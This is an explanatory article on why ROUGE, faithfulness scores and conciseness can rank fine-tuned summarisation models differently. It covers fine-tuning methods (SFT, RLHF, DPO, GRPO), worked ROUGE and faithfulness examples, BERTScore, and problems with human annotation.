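# ROUGE, faithfulness and conciseness: why they can rank fine-tuned summarisation models differently

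## Summaries, reference texts and ways of fine-tuning a model

In automatic summarisation, a computer program turns a text, called the source, into a shorter one that keeps the main information. The source might be a news article, a forum post, a chat or a medical paper. The program is now usually a language model, which has been trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Such a model can often summarise when prompted, but developers who want good summaries of one particular kind commonly fine-tune it, which means training it further on that task.

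Developers usually check whether fine-tuning helped by comparing the model's summary with a reference summary of the same source, typically written by a person. ROUGE, the standard score for this comparison, counts the words and word sequences that the two summaries share. The most common kind of fine-tuning also trains the model to reproduce references from the same collections. The model can therefore learn the reference writers' habits, good or bad, and score higher for reproducing them.

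Summaries are broadly either extractive or abstractive. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) defines extractive summaries as consisting entirely of passages copied from the source, usually whole sentences. Abstractive summaries may use words that the source does not contain. For example, a model might write "Germany beat Argentina 2-0" from an article that uses "victorious" and "win" but not "beat". Copying ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy, but it rules out paraphrase and generalisation. Language models mostly write abstractive summaries, sometimes with long copied stretches. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) contrasts summarisation with translation, where nothing should get lost and almost every word has a counterpart. A summariser has to leave things out, and two competent people will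 often make different choices, so a single reference is only one of many acceptable answers.

### Faithful, true and concise

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the statements in a summary, while factuality is whether those statements are true of the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of a detail that is factual but unfaithful. A BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the vote to become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, but it does not give the year of the election. The journalist's reference summary and one model's summary both include "2016", which is correct but cannot be inferred from the article. Conversely, a summary that repeats an error in its source is faithful but not factual.

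A hallucination is a statement that the source contradicts or does not support. Paraphrases and statements that a reader can infer from the source do not count. Researchers commonly divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both with an article on vaccines, which states that the US regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019" is intrinsic, while a sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic because the article does not mention them. The distinction is not always clear. Maynez and colleagues count "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because it misuses material from the article, although the article neither confirms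 nor contradicts it.

Maynez and colleagues report no consensus on whether a true addition like "2016" is a fault, but they accept background knowledge if it is true and makes the summary better. That is a reasonable view of what readers want from a news summary. It is harder to defend for a summary of a contract or a patient's record, where the reader wants to know what the document contains. Accepting such additions also makes checking more laborious, because checkers can no longer rely on the source alone. A strict measure of faithfulness marks "2016" as unsupported, regardless of whether it is true.

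Conciseness is the absence of unneeded content, and it is easy to confuse with shortness. In one chat from the dataset in *SAMSum Corpus* (Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues, 2019), Blair reminds Chuck that they are seeing their wedding planner after work, at a restaurant called Nonna Rita's. Chuck asks whether he can order the seafood tagliatelle, which he has been dreaming about since their last visit. The seven-word summary "Chuck loves the tagliatelle at Nonna Rita's" would miss the point of the conversation, while the thirteen-word "Blair and Chuck are meeting the wedding planner after work at Nonna Rita's" would convey it with no unneeded content. The reference summary covers the appointment, then adds a second sentence about how good the tagliatelle are. Although a linguist wrote it for the dataset, it is not perfectly concise. It is arguably not perfectly faithful either, because the chat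 supports only that Chuck likes the dish.

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, consider conciseness alongside faithfulness and completeness, which is the share of key-facts that a summary contains. A key-fact is a short sentence stating one important piece of information. Completeness and conciseness conflict in practice, because a model that adds a sentence to be safe may include another key-fact or may only add padding. The right balance depends on the use, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, call the choice "arbitrary" even within a fixed length limit.

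### What each kind of fine-tuning trains a model to do

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities. Fine-tuning methods differ in which texts they make more likely and in what they use as evidence that those texts are good.

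**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce a given target summary word by word. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is for one source and one target

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

θ stands for the model's weights, x for the source, y\* for the target summary and T for its length in tokens. y\*ₜ is the target's t-th token, y\*₍<ₜ₎ is the target tokens before it, and P_θ is the probability the model gives that t-th token. If the model gives every target token a probability of 1, the loss is zero. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30.

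Two features of this loss matter for faithfulness. First, during training the model always continues from the target's earlier words, whereas in use, as See and colleagues describe, it continues from its own output. It is therefore never trained to continue after its own mistakes. Second, as Stiennon and colleagues object, the loss does not distinguish between kinds of error. If the target word is "meet" and the model splits its probability evenly between "meet" and "see", the loss for that word is 0.69. The loss is also 0.69 if the target word is "Chuck" and the model splits its probability evenly between "Chuck" and "Diane", someone else mentioned in the chat, although choosing "Diane" would put the wrong person in the summary. The target need not be written by a human, and Song and colleagues compare SFT on human references with SFT on the highest-scoring of 13 models' summaries.

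**Reinforcement learning (RL)** does without a target text. The model writes summaries itself, something assigns each of them a number, the reward, and training makes high-reward summaries more likely. The reward can be an automatic metric such as ROUGE or a faithfulness score, a practice that Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, describe as widespread. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it comes from people's choices. Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers pairs of summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to give the chosen summary the higher score, and used its scores to train the summariser. The full reward for a summary y of a source x was

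$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score, π_RL(y|x) is the probability of the summary under the model in training, and π_SFT(y|x) is its probability under the supervised model from which training began. The constant β sets the price of moving away from that starting point. Without the second term, training could drift towards odd texts that the reward model happens to overrate, since it has never had to score anything like them.

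PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are two algorithms for carrying this out. Both raise the probability of a summary that did better than expected, lower it for one that did worse, and limit how much any single update can gain from changing a token's probability. They differ in how they estimate the expected reward. PPO trains a second network, the value model or critic, to predict it, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this network is often as large as the summariser. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, has no critic. The model generates a group of outputs for the same input, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four summaries of one article with rewards of 0.9, 0.7,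 0.7 and 0.5 would get advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Because GRPO relies on comparison within the group, developers often run it with many more samples per prompt than other methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If all the summaries in a group share a fault, such as an invented date, the comparison does not discourage it.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** also learns from pairs of summaries, but it needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh summaries during training. This is a real saving with long texts: Song and colleagues chose DPO over PPO because PPO has the model write new summaries at every iteration. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective and showed that one can write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. The reward model then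 drops out, and what remains is a loss on the pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w) - s(y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

For each source x, y_w is the preferred summary and y_l is the rejected one, and 𝔼 is the average over all such triples in the training data. π_θ is the model being trained, with weights θ. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, normally the result of SFT ("ref" here does not mean reference summaries). s(y) is the log-probability of a summary y under π_θ minus its log-probability under π_ref. β again controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

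At the start the two models are identical, s is zero for both summaries, and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred summary by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 1, the bracket holds σ(0.3) and the loss falls to about 0.55. The loss would be the same if the preferred summary's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected one's by 4. DPO rewards widening the gap between the two log-probabilities, which does not by itself guarantee that the preferred summary becomes more likely.

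What a model learns from preference pairs depends on who or what judged the summaries. The judges can be people, as in RLHF. Song and colleagues used a large language model to score the summaries. In their main set-up, they averaged the scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, treated summaries averaging at least 80% as preferred, and paired them with others that scored at least 20 points lower. Ye and colleagues wanted pairs that differed in factual accuracy and little else, so they chose summaries with nearly the same wording and kept a pair only if two automatic metrics gave the same summary the higher score.

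The methods also differ in where their training texts come from. In *DeepSeekMath*'s scheme, SFT uses a fixed collection of texts, DPO uses outputs sampled from the model before DPO training began, and PPO and GRPO use outputs sampled from the current model during training. A fault that first appears halfway through training can therefore lower the reward under PPO or GRPO, while a fixed set of DPO pairs may contain no example of it.

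*LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced a way to fine-tune a model with less memory. Developers freeze the model's original weight matrix W₀ and train a pair of small matrices, B and A, called a LoRA adapter. The layer then uses W₀ + BA. LoRA works with SFT, DPO and RL because it changes which parameters training adjusts but leaves the loss unchanged.

### The datasets

Four English datasets recur in this research, and their references came about in very different ways.

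CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with bullet points written by the two outlets' staff. Nallapati and colleagues joined each article's bullets into one summary of several sentences. XSum, which Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, consists of BBC articles. Each reference summary is the introductory sentence at the top of the page, usually written by the article's author, and the rest of the article is the source. In XSum, 36% of the words in the references do not occur in the article, compared with 17% in both parts of CNN/DailyMail. Some of these words paraphrase the article, while others add information that only the introduction contained. Maynez and colleagues point out that XSum references often include true details missing from the source, such as the year 2016.

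Reddit TL;DR consists of posts from the discussion site Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). That summary is the reference, so the person who wrote the post also wrote the reference, for other users and without instructions. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, a young man asking for advice before a date is "really nervous and excited" and "a bit scared" in his post, but "terrified" in his summary. The researchers kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to reduce the influence of length on judgements of quality.

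SAMSum is the only one of the four with reference summaries that people wrote specifically for summarisation research. Gliwa and colleagues had linguists invent messenger chats because no suitable collection of real ones existed. Language experts then wrote one summary per chat, which had to be rather short, extract the important information, name the speakers and use the third person. Most of the summaries are one to three sentences long, according to *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024).

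| Dataset | Source | Typical source length | Typical reference length | Number of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/DailyMail | news articles | 781 tokens | 56 tokens, 3 to 4 sentences | 312,084 |
| XSum | BBC articles | 431 words | 23 words, 1 sentence | 226,711 |
| Reddit TL;DR (filtered) | forum posts | 313 words | 31 words | 123,169 |
| SAMSum | invented chats | 3 to 30 messages | 1 to 3 sentences | 16,369 |

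Suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of one model to summarise BBC articles. The first is trained with SFT on the XSum references, and the second with DPO on pairs in which the preferred summary is the more faithful one. On new articles, the first copy scores higher on ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE based on the longest series of words that occur in the same order in the summary and the reference. The second scores higher on faithfulness. The first copy's higher ROUGE-L score may mean that it is better at finding the point a journalist would put first, or that it has learned the BBC's phrasing, including the habit of adding years that the article doesn't support, so the two scores alone don't show which model is better.

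## How ROUGE is computed and what it cannot see

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a package of overlap metrics, which score a summary by the wording it shares with a reference summary. Chin-Yew Lin released it in 2004 as a stand-in for human judges, hence "understudy". At the time, researchers mostly compared systems that wrote summaries of the same preset length, according to *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019), and they reported recall, the share of the reference that the summary covers. Recall is a sensible score when systems can't raise it by writing longer summaries. Neural models generate summaries without a preset length, so papers on them usually report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the summary that also occurs in the reference.

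### The formulas

ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams). The number of matches between a summary S and a reference R is

$$m = \sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_S(g),\ \text{count}_R(g)\big)$$

where g runs over all the different n-grams. Because of the minimum, a summary that repeats a matching phrase gets no extra credit for the repetition. If the summary has s n-grams in total and the reference has r, then

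$$P = \frac{m}{s}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{s+r}$$

ROUGE-L uses the same three formulas, with s and r as the numbers of words and m as the length of the longest common subsequence. A common subsequence is a series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with any number of other words in between. ROUGE-L therefore depends on word order but does not require the matching words to be adjacent.

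Suppose an article reports that a council, meeting in the town hall on Monday, voted to approve a new bridge. The reference summary is "The council approved the new bridge on Monday." Three models write:

- A: "The council rejected the new bridge on Monday."
- B: "Councillors voted for the bridge."
- C: "The council approved the new bridge on Monday. Members met in the town hall."

A is false, B is faithful and short, and C is faithful but ends with a sentence that few readers need.

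A program finds the longest common subsequence by filling in a table, shown here for B. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence of B up to that row and the reference up to that column. If the row's word and the column's word match, the cell is one more than the cell diagonally above and to the left. Otherwise it is the larger of the cell above and the cell to the left. Cells outside the table count as zero.

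| | The | council | approved | the | new | bridge | on | Monday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Councillors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| voted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| for | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bridge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the length of the longest common subsequence, which is 2 ("the … bridge"). B has five words and the reference has eight, so B's F1 is 4/13. For A, the longest common subsequence is the seven words other than the verb, and for C it is the whole reference.

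| Summary | Words | ROUGE-L precision | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (false) | 8 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 14/16 = 0.875 | 10/14 = 0.714 |
| B (faithful, short) | 5 | 2/5 = 0.400 | 2/8 = 0.250 | 4/13 = 0.308 | 0 |
| C (faithful, padded) | 14 | 8/14 = 0.571 | 8/8 = 1.000 | 16/22 = 0.727 | 14/20 = 0.700 |

The false summary ranks first on both F1 scores, and C ranks first on recall. B, the faithful short summary, ranks last in every column.

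### Wording

Replacing "approved" with "rejected" reverses the meaning of the sentence but loses only one matching word out of eight. ROUGE gives every word the same weight, so replacing "Monday" with "yesterday" would lower the score by the same amount. B scores far lower because it describes the same event in other words. "Councillors" does not match "council", and "voted for" does not match "approved". B's ROUGE-2 score is zero because it shares no pair of neighbouring words with the reference.

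ROUGE-L takes word order into account, but this gives only a little protection against nonsense. "The new bridge approved the council on Monday" has the same words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is a perfect 1. Its ROUGE-L score is lower, at 0.625, but still twice B's.

Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, call similarity to references a "red herring" because it rewards surface resemblance at the expense of meaning. Averaging over the thousands of articles in a test set evens out random differences in wording, but not consistent differences in style. If one model habitually writes "voted for" where the reference writers put "approved", it will score slightly lower on every article where this comes up.

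### Length

Part of B's low score is due to its length. A five-word summary can match at most five words of the reference, so its F1 cannot exceed 10/13, or 0.769. No five-word summary of this article, however well written, could score higher than the false one.

Even a small cut lowers the score noticeably. "The council approved the new bridge" leaves out only the day, and every word in it matches, but its ROUGE-L F1 is 12/14, or 0.857, just below A's. The full reference followed by "after debate" would score 0.889, so two superfluous words lower the score less than two missing ones. A copy of the reference followed by 35 irrelevant words would still score higher than B.

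Recall never falls when a summary gets longer. Nallapati and colleagues recommended F1 instead because it can penalise longer summaries, but the penalty is often too weak to stop extra words from raising the score. F1 is 2m/(s + r), where m is the number of matching words and s and r are the lengths of the summary and the reference. Adding a word that has a probability p of matching changes the expected F1 to 2(m + p)/(s + r + 1), which is an increase whenever p exceeds m/(s + r), or half the current F1. For a summary with an F1 of 0.38, any extra word with a better than 19% chance of matching raises the expected score. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) points out that precision on its own has the opposite bias and favours concise summaries even when they leave out relevant details.

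Sun and colleagues measured the effect of summary length on ROUGE using the CNN/DailyMail test set. They generated summaries of 50 to 300 words with three simple systems: one that copied sentences from the start of the article, one that picked sentences at random, and TextRank, which picks the sentences most similar to the rest of the article. They also varied the length of summaries from the neural model of See and colleagues, up to about 150 tokens. For all four systems, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 recall kept rising with length. F1 rose steeply at first and then declined slowly, with no improvement beyond 100 words for any system.

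Most of the systems in the literature were on the steep part of that curve. The researchers re-tested 16 of them, with average lengths between 43 and 85 words. Over that range, the ROUGE-1 F1 of randomly chosen sentences rose from 0.245 to 0.296, a gain of five points (ROUGE scores are often multiplied by 100) from length alone. Published improvements are often smaller than that. They then divided each system's F1 by that of random sentences of the same average length, so that a normalised score of 1.4 means 40% better than chance. Several comparisons came out the other way:

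| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Normalised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextRank, limit of 50 words | 50 | 0.345 | 1.331 |
| TextRank, limit of 70 words | 71 | 0.363 | 1.259 |
| Neural extractive model | 82 | 0.409 | 1.384 |
| The same model with its sentences compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 1.473 |
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 1.351 |
| See and colleagues' model, full version | 62 | 0.392 | 1.403 |

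Compressing the extracted sentences lowers plain F1 by almost five points, but after normalisation the compressed version ranks third among the 16 systems. Likewise, copying the first three sentences of an article beat many neural models for years, and some of its advantage came from producing the longest summaries in the comparison.

The normalised score is not neutral either, because short summaries can more easily beat a random baseline by a wide margin, as Sun and colleagues concede. Some of the gain from length is also real, because a longer summary has room for more information. In their pilot study, people rated the informativeness of summaries made from the start of an article at 4.13 out of 7 with a limit of 50 words and 5.22 with a limit of 110. A developer cannot tell from plain F1 whether a model has become better at choosing content or has only learned a length that scores higher.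 The second is quite likely after fine-tuning on references, which teaches the model how long they tend to be.

A comparison of ROUGE scores should at least report the average summary lengths. Some researchers restrict length in the test data. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) kept only examples whose human-written summaries had 95 to 105 words. This makes the reference summaries similar in length, but a model's summaries can still be longer or shorter.

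### One reference and no source

B's score also depends on who wrote the reference. Suppose a second person had summarised the article as "Councillors voted for a new bridge." Against that reference, B, the faithful short summary, ranks first with 0.727, while A scores 0.286 and C scores 0.200. With both references, a program can use each summary's average score or its best one. The averages are 0.580 for A, 0.517 for B and 0.464 for C. The best scores are 0.875 for A and 0.727 for both B and C. The second reference raises B's score considerably, but A still ranks first by either method because it closely matches one of the references.

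*References Matter* (2025) used ROUGE to compare each human summary with other human summaries of the same text, across three collections. SummEval has 100 CNN/DailyMail articles with 11 human summaries each, GUMSum has 48 texts from 12 genres with five each, and DUC2004 has 489 news texts, mostly with four. The average ROUGE-L was 28.5 out of 100 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC2004. A model with a ROUGE-L in the high twenties may therefore be no further from the reference's wording than another person would be.

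They also ranked summarisation models repeatedly, each time drawing one reference per text at random, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For ROUGE-L on SummEval, with 16 older systems and four large language models, τ averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.92. At that average, about one pair of models in five changed order when only the references changed. ROUGE-1 was less stable, at 0.51. On GUMSum, where there were only four models to rank, ROUGE-L averaged 0.35.

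DUC2004 is the exception, with 0.99 for ROUGE-L. *References Matter* suggests that this may be because its summaries are very short, at most 75 characters. The larger number of texts probably helps too. Some ROUGE rankings based on a single reference are still useful, but a small lead on a hundred articles is weak evidence. The four language models' ROUGE-L scores on SummEval, using all the references, ranged from 31.6 to 32.8.

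ROUGE's formulas do not include the article, a problem that more references would not fix. If C had ended with "The mayor was arrested there afterwards" instead of "Members met in the town hall", its scores would be identical, because both sentences have six words and neither adds a match. ROUGE therefore penalises an invented arrest exactly as much as a true but dull detail. It also does not measure whether the reference is correct, so reproducing an error in the reference raises the score.

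In *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2022) describes a master's student who tried several popular summarisation models and got good ROUGE scores. All the summaries the student showed Reiter were deeply flawed, and many contained hallucinations that made them unusable for their intended purpose. The student found this hard to accept because every summarisation paper he had read used ROUGE.

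### Settings and faulty software

The same summary can get different ROUGE-2 scores from different programs, because they prepare the text differently. C's score of 0.700 comes from treating its two sentences as one string of words, so "Monday members" counts as one of its 13 bigrams. A program that collects bigrams sentence by sentence finds 12, which raises C's score to 14/19, or 0.737, and puts it above A.

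ROUGE scores also depend on the software's settings. Many programs offer stemming, which cuts words back to a common stem so that "approves" matches "approved". Some can leave out very common words. Without "the", "on", "for" and "in", A's ROUGE-1 drops from 0.875 to 0.800 and B's from 0.308 to 0.250. *References Matter* reports these choices well. It names the software and lists the settings, including that stemming was on and that common words were kept.

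Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023), a review of more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE, found that authors routinely omit the settings, which makes most reported scores impossible to reproduce. It also found that thousands of papers used non-standard packages with defects that produce incorrect scores. *Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey of speech summarisation, also warns that implementation errors have led to wrong evaluations. Few authors cite their software, so readers often cannot tell which published scores are affected. Scoring all the models' summaries with the same program and settings is safer than copying scores from earlier papers.

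### BERTScore

An obvious remedy for B's misfortune is to give credit for words with similar meanings. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, do this with BERT, a language model that turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token's meaning and on the words around it. Tokens used in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions. If the reference's r tokens have vectors **u**₁ to **u**ᵣ and the summary's s tokens have vectors **v**₁ to **v**ₛ, all scaled to length 1, then

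$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s}\max_{i}\ \mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j$$

and F1 combines the two as before. The product **u**·**v** is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. For recall, each reference token is paired with the most similar token in the summary, and precision works the other way round. An optional weighting lets rare words count for more than common ones.

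The BERTScore paper gives the example reference "people like foreign cars". Metrics based mainly on exact matches score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars", and BERTScore is designed to correct this. It should help B too, since "councillors" resembles "council". Raw scores tend to be close together. On SummEval, *References Matter* reports 89.7 to 90.1 out of 100 for all four language models. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, (F1 − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. This spreads the scores out without changing the ranking.

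BERTScore keeps several of ROUGE's faults:

- It still compares a summary only with the reference. An unsupported statement costs nothing extra for being unsupported, and a mistake in the reference still passes as correct.
- Seven of A's eight words have an identical partner in the reference. "Rejected" and "approved" also occur in much the same contexts, so even the wrong verb probably earns partial credit.
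- Length probably still matters. Sun and colleagues did not test BERTScore, but they compared the openings of articles with reference summaries using five other vector methods, and the similarity rose with length up to about 100 words.
- The choice of reference can still change the ranking. With one reference, BERTScore's average τ was 0.79 on SummEval, better than ROUGE-L's 0.62, but only 0.17 on GUMSum, which was worse.

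BERTScore can match several words of a summary to the same reference word, which ROUGE-N does not allow. BERT can also process only 512 tokens at a time, which *Summarizing Speech* notes is a problem for long material such as meetings. The original tests of BERTScore were on translation and image captions, where there is much less to leave out than in summarisation. Zhang and colleagues found it more robust than other metrics on deliberately misleading paraphrases, but Gehrmann and colleagues conclude from later studies that even current metrics of this kind fail on simple adversarial examples.

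### Why researchers still use ROUGE

ROUGE needs no graphics processor or payment to a model provider and, according to *References Matter*, is easy to adapt to other languages. If authors state their settings, their scores can also be reproduced later. That is harder to ensure with an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare summaries, because its provider may withdraw or change it. An LLM judge's choice can also depend on which of two summaries comes first in the prompt, so *Blind to the Human Touch* presents each pair in both orders and counts inconsistent choices as ties.

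ROUGE also detects missing content when a lot is missing. If a model had written only "Members met in the town hall", its ROUGE-L F1 would be 0.143, and such a score across a whole test set is a clear sign that something has gone wrong. Metrics that check only whether statements are supported would miss this failure, because the sentence is true. ROUGE is therefore a reasonable way to detect large failures during fine-tuning, such as a model starting to produce fragments or summarising the wrong part of its source. It is less suitable for choosing between two models that both work, because they may differ only in phrasing, length or a single wrong verb.

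That is still very common. Reiter cites a count for 2021 in which every paper that introduced a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences used ROUGE, and 69% used nothing else. *References Matter* surveyed summarisation papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found ROUGE in 79% and BERTScore in 44%. The survey's figures are slightly too low because it included some papers that did not evaluate any models.

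Newer evaluation methods have mostly been added alongside ROUGE rather than replacing it. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025, 22% of them on summarisation. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation, which appeared in 43%. About 95% of papers used automatic metrics throughout the period, and ROUGE and BLEU, its counterpart in translation, remained primary measures. The study also found that researchers tend to use these metrics as broad proxies for quality, without specifying which aspect of a text they are meant to measure.

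## Measuring faithfulness against the source

A faithfulness measure compares a summary with its source instead of with a reference. A checker, which can be a person or a program, divides the summary into units such as sentences, decides whether the source supports each one, and calculates

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of units that the source supports}}{\text{number of units in the summary}}$$

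For the council article, this formula ranks A last, although ROUGE's F1 scores rank it first. A ("The council rejected the new bridge on Monday") is one false sentence and scores 0/1. B ("Councillors voted for the bridge") scores 1/1. C scores 2/2, because the article reports that the council met in the town hall. If C instead ended with the invented claim that the mayor was arrested, it would score 1/2, but its ROUGE scores would not change. B and C get the same score because padding is faithful as long as the source supports it.

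### Sentences, claims and whole summaries

Many methods check claims, short statements of a single fact, instead of sentences. A program might split A into "The council took a decision about a new bridge", "The decision was to reject it" and "The council took the decision on Monday". The article supports two of the three, so A now scores 0.67. Another program might split A into "The council rejected the new bridge" and "The council rejected the new bridge on Monday". Both are false, and A is back to 0. With the first way of splitting, the scores are:

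| Summary | By sentence | By claim | Every unit supported? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (false) | 0/1 = 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 | no |
| B (faithful, short) | 1/1 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 | yes |
| C (faithful, padded) | 2/2 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 | yes |
| C with the invented arrest | 1/2 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 | no |

*Mycelium*, a review of hallucination benchmarks (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), concludes that claim-level results are not interchangeable if researchers split the text into claims differently, even if they check the claims in similar ways. Two models' claim scores are therefore comparable only if the same program split both models' summaries.

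The share of supported units also rises when a model adds statements that the source supports. Adding "Members met in the town hall" to summary A would raise its sentence score from 0 to 0.50 without correcting anything. The strict rule in the last column avoids this by counting a summary as faithful only if the source supports every unit. The model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that fail this rule.

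The strict rule is also biased by length, but in the opposite direction. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing an error, 14% of three-sentence summaries fail and 34% of eight-sentence ones do. A model that has learned from short references to write less will therefore have a lower hallucination rate even if its sentences are no more accurate.

### Human annotation

Researchers usually test automatic methods against human labels. Annotators receive the source, the summary and a set of guidelines, and label each sentence, each claim or the whole summary. Researchers then merge the labels in different ways, and *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. In QAGS-C, three annotators judge each sentence, the majority decides, and a summary passes only if all its sentences do. In SummEval, annotators rate the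 consistency of a whole summary from 1 to 5, and the version researchers commonly use to test detectors counts a summary as faithful only if all three experts gave it a 5.

Agreement between two annotators is often reported as Cohen's κ,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of units on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The correction matters because most sentences are usually supported. If two annotators each label 90% of sentences as supported, they would agree on 82% by chance. Actual agreement on 90% then gives a κ of only 0.44.

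κ can be high when annotators are trained and error categories are clear. In *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of novel summaries, two language-technology researchers reached a κ of 0.82 for errors about time and 1.00 for wrong numbers and invented events. Such high agreement is unusual. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of faithfulness evaluation, reports consistently low agreement, especially on summaries that paraphrase heavily. In SummEval, experts' and crowd workers' judgements did not correlate.

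Annotators who agree that there is an error may still disagree about where it begins and ends. In A, one might mark "rejected" and another "rejected the new bridge". These two spans score 0 on exact match and 0.52 on an F1 based on shared characters. Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator of one English hallucination dataset with the majority of the others, and the average score was 0.288 for exact matches and 0.653 for characters. They also show that one detector's output can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation is by character, word, entity or sentence.

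A less obvious weakness of labels for whole summaries is that annotators may not follow the rule that a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested this by having five language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then combining each summary's verdicts by taking either the lowest (the strict rule) or the mean. The human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

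A single mistake by the judging model can more easily change the lowest verdict, which could explain part of the pattern. The researchers therefore had a person label 492 sentences, and found the models' error rates low enough for their test to be valid. A person also reviewed a sample of summaries that annotators had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentences, and found that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. An automatic metric can therefore agree better with the annotators' labels if it gives less weight to isolated errors.

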